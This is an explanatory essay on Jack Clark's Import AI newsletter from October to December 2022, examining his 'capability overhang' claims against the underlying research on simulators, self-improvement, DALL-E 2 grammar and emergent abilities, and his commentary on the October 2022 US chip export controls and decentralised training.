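# Jack Clark's Import AI, October to December 2022: chip export controls, Galactica, ChatGPT and Constitutional AI

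## The newsletter, its author and what the issues covered

*Import AI* is a newsletter on artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, who writes it, was a technology reporter before he co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The newsletter comes out roughly once a week. Each issue summarises a handful of new papers, products and government documents, gives Clark's opinion of them, and ends with a very short science fiction story.

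Between 3 October and 13 December 2022, Clark published nine issues, numbers 304 to 312. Four events of that autumn now seem more important than most of what those issues covered, but Clark gave them less coverage than a reader looking back might expect. On 7 October the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China (the October 7 controls). On 15 November Meta, the owner of Facebook, released an online demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific text, and took it down two days later. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. On 15 December Anthropic published a paper on Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to be harmless using feedback from an AI that follows written principles.

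### Jack Clark

Clark writes on the newsletter's subscription page that he covered distributed systems (many computers working together as one) for the technology news site The Register, and then neural networks for Bloomberg. He calls himself the only reporter in the world on either beat at the time. A former Bloomberg editor recalled in Entrepreneur that Clark was already pushing to write about AI in 2015, when very few people were thinking about it, and that his plan to leave for OpenAI in 2016 had seemed a terrible idea. Other sites that linked to Clark's blog described him as OpenAI's strategy and communications director, and later as its policy director. He then co-founded Anthropic, and he still gives co-founder as his role on the subscription page.

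Clark also led Anthropic's policy team in 2023 and described its work in a forum comment that year. The team briefed policymakers on how AI systems change as developers make them larger. It pushed for better ways to measure safety, much of it through NIST, the US standards institute. It also answered more and more questions from officials, who had become far more interested in AI since ChatGPT. Clark wrote that the team aimed to give impartial advice, including on points that did not favour Anthropic. He acknowledged that this was also strategic, because he expected policymakers to give more weight to labs that had "showed up" early as the stakes rose.

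Clark worked for Anthropic, one of the companies competing in the field he summarised each week, and many items concerned its business. In late October 2022, the open research group CarperAI announced that it would release a language model trained on human feedback. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 307*, thought this would be good for researchers but would also magnify misuse, and he named Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of the proprietary labs where such models had mostly stayed. He did not mention there that he worked for Anthropic. The item is fair enough, but CarperAI was proposing to give away the kind of model that Anthropic kept in-house, and a newcomer could not have told from the item that Clark had an interest in whether such models were released.

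Clark was more open in *Import AI 320*, from March 2023, where he introduced an item on forecasts of AI progress by saying that he worked at a company that influenced the pace of that progress, and that he also wrote about it and advised on policy in light of it. He also criticized his own industry. When Google declined to release a music generator in early 2023, he complained of leaving AI development to "a tiny group of companies following the logic of markets", which is a fair description of Anthropic's position too, and wondered what publicly funded research groups would have done instead.

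The more likely bias is in what Clark emphasises. He writes repeatedly about how poorly anyone can test what AI models do, and his team at Anthropic was asking governments to fund and organise the measurement and monitoring of AI systems. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and he may well have joined Anthropic because he already believed it, but his newsletter and his job are not independent evidence for it.

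### The shape of an issue

The items follow a pattern, as one in *Import AI 305*, from October 2022, shows. It covers AlphaTensor, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), one of the most common operations in machine learning. Clark starts with a headline and a one-line aside between ellipses. He then summarizes the work, largely in DeepMind's own words, and includes a claim by its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, of efficiency gains of 10–20% across trillions of calculations a day. Under the label "Possibly overhyped", Clark admits that he first took the result for a speed-up that was ready to use. He quotes James Bradbury's objection that the new algorithms do little for the low-precision arithmetic behind most machine learning. The item also includes a paragraph on method, which describes how DeepMind turned the search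 for an algorithm into a single-player game, scored by how many operations the player needs to reach the right answer.

Next comes a passage labelled "Why this matters", which appears in nearly every item. Clark took this to mean that people had begun to use AI to improve the tools they use to build AI. The item ends with links to DeepMind's blog post, the code and the paper in *Nature*.

This division helps anyone using the newsletter as evidence, because the figures in the summary are generally the developers' own and the opinions are Clark's. He did sometimes question the figures. In *Import AI 309*, he objected that the hundreds of researchers who built BLOOM, a large open language model, had compared it with a notably weak model, which made BLOOM "look weirdly good". He added that on programming tasks it did about as well as a model roughly a ninth of its size. Readers who suspect Clark,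 a founder of Anthropic, of unfairly criticizing an open rival can check both points against the paper.

The story at the end is usually headed "Tech Tales", though Clark omitted the heading in issues 305 and 311. The stories are fiction, and their narrators do not speak for him. Below each one he lists "Things that inspired this story", and these lists are sometimes the only place an issue refers to a news event.

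### Terms that Clark takes for granted

Clark writes for people who know the field, and six terms come up constantly.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) defines a language model as a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a statement to the US Senate for Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, Brooks described them as the billions of settings that define how a model performs. When Clark writes "6bn" or "176B" after a model's name, he is giving its number of parameters.

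A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, and AI developers now use hundreds or thousands of them at once. Clark reports that the BLOOM team used 384 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for about three and a half months to train a model with 176 billion parameters. Because training a large model takes so many chips, a government that wants to slow another country's AI work might start by restricting its access to them.

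Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) describes how Meta used fine-tuning to build CICERO, a system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and fine-tuned it on more than 40,000 games between people.

Fine-tuning a model on instructions can outweigh a large difference in size. In March 2023 Clark asked two models for a story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges. A 20-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on instructions wrote a passable opening about brass and copper clocks that were all very angry. The other model had 175 billion parameters but no instruction fine-tuning, and it kept repeating the sentence "I am a clock". Clark acknowledged that more careful prompting would have got a better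 story from the larger model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Clark called the results "way, way better" for most tasks, and likened a model with RLHF to a machine gun and one without it to a pistol.

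A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets researchers compare models. Amazon's Mintaka, for example, has 20,000 questions with answers, in nine languages. A good baseline model got 38% right in English. In *Import AI 306*, Clark (2022) predicted that some model would average above 90% by December 2023. A single benchmark can mislead, because developers may build a system that does well on that test but badly elsewhere. In *Import AI 308*, Clark (2022) therefore welcomed a speech-recognition benchmark that combines eight datasets.

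### The issues beside the events

The table puts the issues and the four events in order of date. The last column shows which of the four Clark mentioned.

| Date | Issue or event | Main subjects | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Oct 2022 | Issue 304 | Video generation at Meta; OpenAI's Whisper; Rep. Eshoo's letter on Stable Diffusion | None |
| 7 Oct | *US chip export controls* | | |
| 11 Oct | Issue 305 | GPT-3 imitating survey respondents; AlphaTensor; White House "Bill of Rights" for AI | None |
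| 17 Oct | Issue 306 | Mintaka; a language model linked to a physics simulator; AI at Diplomacy | None |
| 25 Oct | Issue 307 | Chip controls; a possible lawsuit over GitHub Copilot; Stability AI's $101 million | Export controls |
| 31 Oct | Issue 308 | DALL-E 2's errors; a language model that improves its own reasoning; a large code dataset | None |
| 14 Nov | Issue 309 | Bias in image generators; BLOOM; Chinese and Russian uses of AI | None |
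| 15 Nov | *Galactica demo (withdrawn 17 Nov)* | | |
| 28 Nov | Issue 310 | Unexpected abilities of language models; CICERO; how AlphaZero learns chess | None |
| 30 Nov | *ChatGPT* | | |
| 5 Dec | Issue 311 | GPT-JT, a model trained over slow internet links; Stable Diffusion on Apple chips; the arms company Anduril | Export controls; ChatGPT (story only) |
| 13 Dec | Issue 312 | Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers; Amazon's inventory system; a Chinese AI security contest | ChatGPT |
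| 15 Dec | *Constitutional AI paper* | | |
| 3 Jan 2023 | Issue 313 | Google's robot model RT-1; a small medical language model; music from an image generator | Galactica (one score); ChatGPT (story only) |

*Import AI 304* came out four days before the October 7 chip controls and mentioned export controls twice. Clark (2022) reported on a letter to the White House from Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run or alter a model, and Eshoo called the release unsafe. She asked officials to consider export controls on such models. In another item, on a Chinese programming model, Clark referred to a "recent A100/H100 US-China trade ban", which was an earlier restriction on two Nvidia chips.

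Clark was slow to cover the export controls themselves. Issue 305, which came out four days after the controls, covered a White House document on AI rights but had nothing on chips. Issue 307, eighteen days after the controls, opens with a few sentences on them and refers the reader to an outside analysis. Clark (2022) returns to them in *Import AI 311*, at the end of the item on GPT-JT, where he asks what training over ordinary internet links might mean for China.

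Timing may explain much of Galactica's absence from the newsletter in late 2022. Meta released the demo the day after issue 309 and withdrew it eleven days before issue 310. Still, issue 310 was a natural place to mention it, because Clark covered another Meta system, CICERO, and praised public demos of AI models, each worth "about ten thousand words" in his experience. The name first appears in *Import AI 313*, where Clark (2023) gives Galactica's score on a medical benchmark (77.6, against 74.4 for the smaller model being discussed).

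ChatGPT had been public for five days when issue 311 came out, and Clark mentioned it only among the inspirations for the closing story, in which people spit into a device to prove they are human before entering a part of the internet closed to machines. A week later he covered the programming site Stack Overflow's ban on answers written with ChatGPT, but neither issue had an item on the launch itself. This may be partly because he used to work at OpenAI. "I rarely write about OpenAI releases on Import AI", he wrote in a later post, quoted in a link notice under issue 304. He gave his former job as one reason and named Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system and a subject of issue 304, as a recent exception.

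Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI appeared two days after issue 312, and Clark then took time off over Christmas. He did not mention the method in any issue from 313 to 320, which came out in March 2023. He did mention other Anthropic research, listing a paper on using language models to write tests of language models as an inspiration for the story in issue 313. He may have held back from promoting his employer's work, or simply had other things to write about when he came back, so the omission doesn't show what he thought of the method.

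ChatGPT, by contrast, comes up in six of the seven issues from 314 to 320, which ran from January to March 2023. The topics include a machine-learning conference's ban on papers written by language models, spam websites, and a right-wing social network's plan for a Christian chatbot. By March, Clark was writing that systems like ChatGPT had irreversibly raised awareness of AI in most developed economies, and that "tons of policymakers" were now looking for ideas.

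## The claim that models could do more than anyone had found

Between 17 October and 28 November 2022, Clark used the phrase "capability overhang" or "capabilities overhang" when discussing four pieces of research. The phrase means the gap between what people can get an existing AI model to do and what its developers and users know it can do. If the gap is large, a company can test a model honestly, release it, and still have little idea what the public will do with it.

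The phrase first appeared in issue 306, where Clark described a Google method for attaching a language model to a physics simulator. He concluded that AI systems had more capabilities "than we know about", and that people could improve them a lot without inventing new AI technology. He compared the model to an explosives expert, who is vaguely dangerous with a pen and paper and far more dangerous with a digital scale, a calculator and laser rangefinders.

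Clark used the phrase twice in issue 308. In an item on the mistakes of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, he wrote that such models had "way more strengths and weaknesses than their developers currently realize". The other item covered a Google language model that improved by training on its own answers, and he took this as a sign that language models were "much more powerful than they appear". Issue 310 covered *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), a list by the Google researcher Jason Wei. Clark called the available ways of exploring models "very juvenile" and asked about all the abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

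Clark used one phrase for abilities that a model already has but nobody has tested, for improvements that come from attaching a tool or training the model further, and for unknown weaknesses. The differences matter to anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Better tests can reveal an ability that the model already has. But a tester has to think of attaching a simulator to learn what the model can do with one, and tests of the released model show little about what it could do after someone else retrains it.

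### A physics simulator in the prompt

GPT-3 was asked which of two baseballs falls faster, and it answered that the heavier one does. *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark with 39 types of such questions, covering motion, friction, free fall, thrown objects, collisions and slopes. The questions are only about which object is faster or heavier, so a model can't answer them with arithmetic alone. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 38.2% right when given five worked examples.

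Their method has four steps. A small language model turns the question into code for a simulation, so that "X is heavier than Y" might become masses of 10 and 1. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, runs the code. A program then turns the outcome into a one-line hint, for example that the two balls take the same time to reach the ground, and adds it to the prompt. Finally, the main language model uses the hint to answer the question.

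With the hints, Google's PaLM model (540 billion parameters) went from 39.4% to 92.5%. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, went from 68.6% to 99.1%.

Most of that gain came from the simulator. Liu and colleagues also used MuJoCo to produce the benchmark's correct answers, so a correct hint nearly gives away the answer. When they gave GPT-3 hints from incorrect simulations, its score fell from 84.2% to 39.6%, about what it got with no hints. Without the simulator, worked examples with the reasoning written out brought GPT-3 to 42.8%, and taking a vote among several answers produced this way brought it to 46.9%. If GPT-3 had already known the physics, these methods should have raised its score more.

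Clark also called the technique "pretty generic", since it only involved sending data to outside software and getting data back. That was optimistic for 2022, because Liu and colleagues had to write a simulation template for each of the 39 question types, and they trained the small model on 200,000 pairs of questions and code.

The same experiments contain better evidence for an overhang than the results Clark quoted. With hints, GPT-3 scored 51.9% without worked examples and 84.2% with five. On free fall, its score rose from 30.3% to 89.8%. The simulator was the same each time, so GPT-3 could evidently use the hints, and a tester who gave it no examples would have badly underrated it. When the models had examples, hints added only about 10 points to the score of a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, against 46 for the large one, so the large model's advantage was skill at using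 information in a prompt.

### A model trained on its own answers

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), posted eleven days before issue 308, describes a way to train PaLM further without giving it any correct answers. PaLM answers each practice question 32 times, writing out its reasoning. The researchers then fine-tune it on every piece of reasoning that led to the most common final answer. Using agreement in place of known answers works because the answers PaLM gave most consistently were also more likely to be right, though a mistake it made consistently would also go into the training data.

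The scores in the table come from the conference version of the paper (Huang and colleagues, 2023). The first three columns show PaLM's scores before the extra training. In the "voting" columns, PaLM answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | With reasoning | Reasoning and voting | Voting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 17.9% | 56.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
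| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 60.0% | 70.6% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (commonsense) | 87.1% | 85.2% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA (commonsense) | 84.4% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 (does one sentence follow from another?) | 55.8% | 58.9% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 (the same task) | 55.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

On the maths problems, PaLM scored 17.9% when asked only for direct answers and 74.4% when it used 32 reasoned answers, a gain of 56.5 points without any change to its parameters. This is the clearest case in the four items of a model already having an ability that an ordinary test would miss. Fine-tuning then added 7.7 points, but much of its benefit was that PaLM needed fewer answers to do well. After fine-tuning, it scored 73.5% with a single reasoned answer, nearly as much as the original got from 32.

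The maths result is unusual, though. On ARC-Challenge, PaLM did slightly worse when it wrote out its reasoning, and voting put it only 1.6 points above its direct answers. Hidden ability on the scale of the maths result seems to appear when a question takes several steps and a direct answer leaves no room for them.

Clark's headline promised "Recursively self-improving LMs (!!!)", which suggests a model that keeps improving itself. But Huang and colleagues describe one round of fine-tuning, using questions chosen by people and sample reasoning written by people. They also tested a version that needed less human input, in which PaLM invented most of its own practice questions from ten real ones. It reached 78.1% on the maths problems with voting. The fine-tuned model also improved on six benchmarks that it hadn't practised on, by between 1 and about 10 points.

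In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh and colleagues later repeated this kind of loop a few times with a newer model, PaLM 2. They kept only answers that passed an outside check, such as maths solutions with the correct result, and the model did significantly better than one fine-tuned only on human-written solutions. The check supplies information that the model doesn't have, so these gains are better described as the result of further training than as abilities the model already had.

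### DALL-E 2's trouble with grammar

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight features of grammar: pronouns, passives, word order, coordination (joining clauses with "and"), comparatives, negation, ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in) and ambiguity. They counted the first set of images for each prompt, with no selection, and found poor performance on all eight. When asked for a woman without a handbag, DALL-E 2 drew a woman with one. When asked for a man drinking water and a woman drinking orange juice, it gave both orange juice. It didn't reliably distinguish a man chasing a dog from a dog chasing a man.

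Clark thought some of the tests were ambiguous, and wondered what the visual difference could be between "the woman broke the vase" and "the vase was broken by the woman". The two sentences describe the same event, so DALL-E 2 should have drawn the same scene for both. But most of its images for the passive sentence showed no woman, no act of breaking and no clear sign that a vase had just broken.

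Leivada and colleagues point out that young children master all of this, and take the failures as a sign that such systems process language in a fundamentally different way from people. The comparison is loose because the children's ages come from other researchers' work, much of it on whether children understand a sentence. A four-year-old who understands "the man is chasing the dog" might not draw it any better than DALL-E 2 did. Leivada and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no settled rule for how many people must agree that an image fits before it counts as a success.

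One of their results suggests that a tester could underrate DALL-E 2 by trying only one wording of a prompt. The model produced better images for "The man gave a letter to the woman" than for "the man gave the woman a letter", although the two sentences mean the same thing.

Still, the study is mainly about weaknesses, and Clark changes the meaning of "overhang" by applying it here. If the gap includes unknown weaknesses, models may be better or worse than people think, and the claim becomes that nobody knows very well what these systems do. That is easier to defend than the claim in issue 310 that models are "far more capable than we think". Even so, the study has no evidence about what OpenAI's developers had realised, and some of the failures were already public, since Leivada and colleagues cite earlier work on DALL-E 2's problems with negation and relations between objects.

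Marcus and Davis, two long-standing critics of the field, cite a later, larger study that found the next version, DALL-E 3, still unreliable with relations, numbers and some kinds of negation.

### Emergent abilities and the "mirage" objection

Wei had defined "emergent ability" earlier in 2022 with Zoph, Raffel and colleagues, in *Emergent abilities of large language models*. An ability is emergent if models score close to random guessing on a task until they reach a certain size and then do much better, an improvement nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives the example of three-digit addition: a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

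Wei's list has 137 entries, of which 118 come from two large collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Another 12 are ways of prompting or training that work only on large models. The list can't include abilities that nobody has tested, so Clark was extrapolating. If two collections revealed this many, other tests would presumably reveal more. That is reasonable, but the number 137 may exaggerate the case. In 44 entries, the model Chinchilla rose above chance on an MMLU exam subject such as marketing, virology or philosophy. Those could be 44 separate abilities, or mostly one improvement at answering exam questions.

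The list isn't independent of the other evidence either. Wei also co-wrote *Mind's Eye*, and Shixiang Shane Gu worked on both that paper and the self-improvement paper. Three of Clark's four examples therefore come from a small group of Google researchers who often worked with the same model.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) was the most serious challenge to the list. It argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from how researchers marked the answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

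| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

As models grow, the chance of getting each token right might rise from 0.8 to 0.95. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score on the strict test jumps from 11% to 60%. A test with few questions makes the jump look even sharper. The model in the top row would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task. Tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the curves from this simple model look much like the published ones.

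They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two kinds of all-or-nothing scoring. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a strict enough score.

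The objection has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they aren't claiming language models can never have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence. All-or-nothing marking is also sometimes appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model that goes from getting 11% of sums right to getting 60% right has become much more useful to someone who needs correct sums.

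Clark had written that emergence was "inherently unpredictable" and that large models therefore tended to have hidden capabilities. But if the underlying skill grows smoothly, emergence is not inherently unpredictable, at least for tasks developers have thought of, because they can measure the skill in small models and forecast it in large ones.

But an overhang doesn't depend on sudden jumps, because even an ability that grew smoothly stays unknown if nobody tests for it. Wei also argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that emergence matters partly because nobody has tested every possible task. Clark complained about juvenile testing while his employer was lobbying for better measurement, but his critics' arithmetic experiments support the complaint. The small GPT-3 models had a little skill at addition all along, and the standard tests were too crude to detect it.

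### From GPT-4 to 2026

In March 2023 Clark applied the idea to GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, in a remark that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on his blog. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue" about the true extent of what GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either. He expected people to find out together over the coming years. ChatGPT, released four months earlier, may have been another example. In this form the claim is almost impossible to refute, since nobody can list everything that a general-purpose system might do. A better test is whether people later get much more out of a model without changing its parameters, as they did with PaLM on maths.

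Clark made one forecast in this period with a number and a deadline. He expected a "one-shot" model to average above 90% on the Mintaka question set by December 2023. "One-shot" presumably means that the model sees a single example instead of training on the task. He didn't specify whether the average should cover every language, although the baseline model had done worse outside English, at 31%. Without a Mintaka score from late 2023, we can't tell whether he was right. Even a correct forecast wouldn't have shown much about overhang, because a new and better model could have passed 90% without the models of October 2022 having had any hidden ability.

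Researchers have since taken the idea behind Mind's Eye in two directions. *MindJourney* (2025) keeps the simulator outside the model. To help the model answer questions about the layout of a scene in a photograph, a second AI system generates views of the scene from other positions. The main model picks out the most informative views and uses them to answer. With no extra training, this improved the results of all four models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and set new records on the benchmark. A test of o1 by itself would have understated what a user could do with it. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) instead trains models to simulate within their own reasoning. The model first learns from examples built from real attempts at a task, then practises with feedback on both its results and the situations it passes through. The paper reports better planning in a box-pushing puzzle, simulated household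 tasks and the operation of an Android phone. Because the model gains this ability from training, its success is not evidence that the original model already had it.

Linguists are also still finding weaknesses, as Clark expected when he welcomed the DALL-E 2 study. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes experiments with a made-up verb, "blorked", in active and passive sentences. The researchers chose surrounding nouns that made the verb's meaning hard or impossible to work out, so that people and models would have to rely on grammar alone. People did about equally well on both kinds of sentence, and those who thought they had worked out a meaning did no better than the rest. The language models were reliably less accurate on the passives. A test that used only familiar verbs might well have missed this, because a model can do well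 on those by drawing on what it has already read about them.

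## The chip export controls and whether pooled computers could get round them

Attaching a simulator to an existing model or asking it for more answers can improve it without much new hardware, but training a new model takes many GPUs. In 2022 the best GPUs were American designs, and the US government tried to keep them out of China with the October 7 controls. Clark commented on the controls twice, and the second time he asked whether China might train models by pooling many ordinary computers instead.

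### What the controls restricted

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the official text of the rule as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule requires a licence to send a chip to China if the chip meets both of these thresholds. First, its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is at least 4,800. That works out at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Second, it can exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions together and excluding its links to memory.

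The controls apply only to chips that reach the thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips, so China could go on buying fast chips that work mostly alone, such as those in games consoles. A manufacturer could also make a restricted chip legal to export by slowing its links, without reducing its computing speed.

The Bureau said it would normally refuse licences for China. It also claimed authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, so a factory in Taiwan could not simply take over the orders.

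The Bureau restricted a wider range of chips and parts if the exporter knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. A computer counted as one if it could do 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (a cube with sides of about 10.5 metres). The Bureau also cut off 28 already blacklisted Chinese organisations, including several national supercomputing centres, from more foreign-made goods.

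The limits on chipmaking covered whole factories. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained to companies that they would need a licence to send any American tool or component to a Chinese factory capable of making:

- processors with three-dimensional transistors, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or better
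- storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 or more layers

Suppliers also needed a licence for anything that would help China build its own chipmaking machines. The restrictions on "US persons" applied to citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. An American engineer needed a licence to service a machine in one of these factories, even if US export law didn't otherwise cover the machine.

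The Bureau said it was concerned about nuclear and missile design, military planning and mass surveillance. Kendler said the old aim of a relative advantage over competitors was no longer enough, and that the US now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

### Allen's four chokepoints

Clark recommended *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen. Allen directed an AI governance project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He explained why the US had given up on restricting only the Chinese military. In 2015 the US had stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres, but the military bought them through shell companies and used them to build new leading supercomputers.

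Banning chip sales to everyone in China could still have backfired. News of the first restrictions had come out in September 2022, and critics pointed out that Chinese chip designers had struggled mainly because customers preferred Nvidia. A ban would give those designers the customers they lacked. Allen thought this was sound reasoning about the September restrictions, but that the October rule answered it by squeezing four chokepoints at once:

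- **AI chip designs.** China could no longer buy the best chips. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, partly because so much AI software depended on CUDA, its programming system.
- **Chip design software.** Three companies, all based mainly in the US, dominated it. A Chinese company that designed an advanced AI chip anyway, with pirated software for example, could not have it made abroad.
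- **Chipmaking equipment.** Chinese factories would struggle to make the chips themselves, because advanced production depended on American machines and on visits from the engineers who maintained them.
- **Components for that equipment.** If China tried to build its own machines, it would have to do so without American parts. Allen thought this was the most durable of the four advantages.

Allen also expected the US to leave the chip thresholds where they were, so that China would fall further behind as everyone else's chips improved.

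In issue 307, Clark called Allen's piece the best thing to read about the controls, and summarised them as powerful, overlapping actions "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry". He thought they were a huge deal, and told readers to prepare for a response from the Chinese government.

Most of China's chipmaking capacity was in older types of chip that the rule did not restrict, so "destroy" is too strong, although Allen did describe the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". Allen worried that China might concentrate on those older chips and gain leverage over the countries that buy them for cars, aircraft and washing machines.

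Clark was right to expect a response, although he didn't say when it would come or what form it would take. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China has had controls since 2023 on some of the materials it supplies to American manufacturers, including gallium, germanium and graphite. In October 2025 it announced worldwide controls on rare earths, then agreed to suspend them in return for a one-year suspension of a US rule on companies affiliated with blacklisted ones. China had found chokepoints of its own, although that bargain was about a later American measure and so wasn't a direct reply to the October 7 controls.

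### Training over ordinary internet links

Clark's other comment came six weeks later, in an item on GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter model. *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022) describes how the AI company Together trained the model on a mixture of GPUs joined by slow internet links. Clark saw this as "an attack on the political economy of AI", because until then a few groups with big, centralised computers had done most of the important work. He said it was unclear whether pooled machines could match those groups, since GPT-JT was tiny, but that the implications would be huge if the technique scaled up.

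He then turned to China, whose AI ambitions the export controls had recently "clipped". He wrote that access to the best chips might not matter so much if a country of more than a billion people could combine its computers and train a model with the focus of an authoritarian regime. He offered this as "food for thought" and didn't develop it further.

The obstacle is the time it takes the computers to exchange data. In the usual method, several machines each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. After each step they exchange their results so the copies stay identical. At two bytes each, 6 billion 16-bit numbers take up 12 gigabytes, or 96 gigabits. The table shows how long it takes to send them once.

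| Connection | Speed | Time to send 12 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT's internet links | 1 gigabit a second (Gbps) | 96 seconds |
| Data-centre network, low end | 100 Gbps | 0.96 seconds |
| Data-centre network, high end | 1,600 Gbps | 0.06 seconds |
| Chip at the export threshold | 600 gigabytes a second (4,800 Gbps) | 0.02 seconds |

The last figure is a best case, because the 600 gigabytes per second covers both directions. If the chip can send at only half that rate, it needs 0.04 seconds, but the internet link is still thousands of times slower.

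Together calculated that the usual method would have made each machine exchange 633 terabytes during training, about 53,000 times the size of the model. At 1 Gbps, sending that much would have taken 1,440 hours, or two months. Instead, Together let the machines train separately for stretches and skip most of the exchanges at random. This cut the total to 12.7 terabytes, about a fiftieth as much, which takes around 28 hours to send. Communication then added less than 50% to the training time. The savings are limited because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately.

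GPT-JT doesn't show that pooled computers can train a model from scratch, though. Together started with GPT-J, a finished model from the open research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on 3.53 billion tokens. EleutherAI had trained GPT-J on about 400 billion, so the decentralised training used less than 1% of the total tokens. Clark quoted Together's description of GPT-JT as a variant of GPT-J, but his headline said that a distributed team had trained "a good 6bn parameter GPT model", from which a reader could easily have assumed that the team started from nothing.

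Later projects dealt with that weakness. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch, using machines on three continents. In 2025 it further trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers that outsiders contributed. Decentralised training from scratch is therefore possible, but both models were small for their time. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters.

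Larger models make the problem worse. A model with a trillion parameters is two terabytes in 16-bit form and takes almost four and a half hours to send at 1 Gbps. It also won't fit on one ordinary machine, so several machines have to share a single copy and pass intermediate results to each other within every step. Skipping the exchanges between copies doesn't reduce this traffic.

A government would have better options than home internet connections. China could link its data centres with fast fibre and use the same tricks to reduce the data they send. This would weaken the controls' communication threshold, which is based on the assumption that chips with slow links are much less useful for training large models. But pooling doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. If the chips China can get are a fifth as fast, it needs five times as many, and probably a lot more electricity. Pooling could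 therefore help China use the chips it has, but the controls would still limit how much computing it could afford.

### Four years of controls

Allen had warned about easier ways round the rule. The 2022 restrictions applied to American-owned companies in China but not to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company could therefore buy more chips than it needed for its foreign data centres and smuggle the extras home. Chinese organisations could also switch between shell companies within days or weeks, and Congress had given the Bureau little new money to catch them.

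The US closed the ownership gap about a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide licence requirement for sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the Bureau had to remind exporters in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. Exporters were confused partly because the Bureau had announced a year earlier that it wouldn't enforce parts of a different chip rule.

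US policy also loosened in places. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing some chip sales to China, including that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed 50% of those to American customers. Allen had expected a near-total ban on advanced chips, with fixed thresholds.

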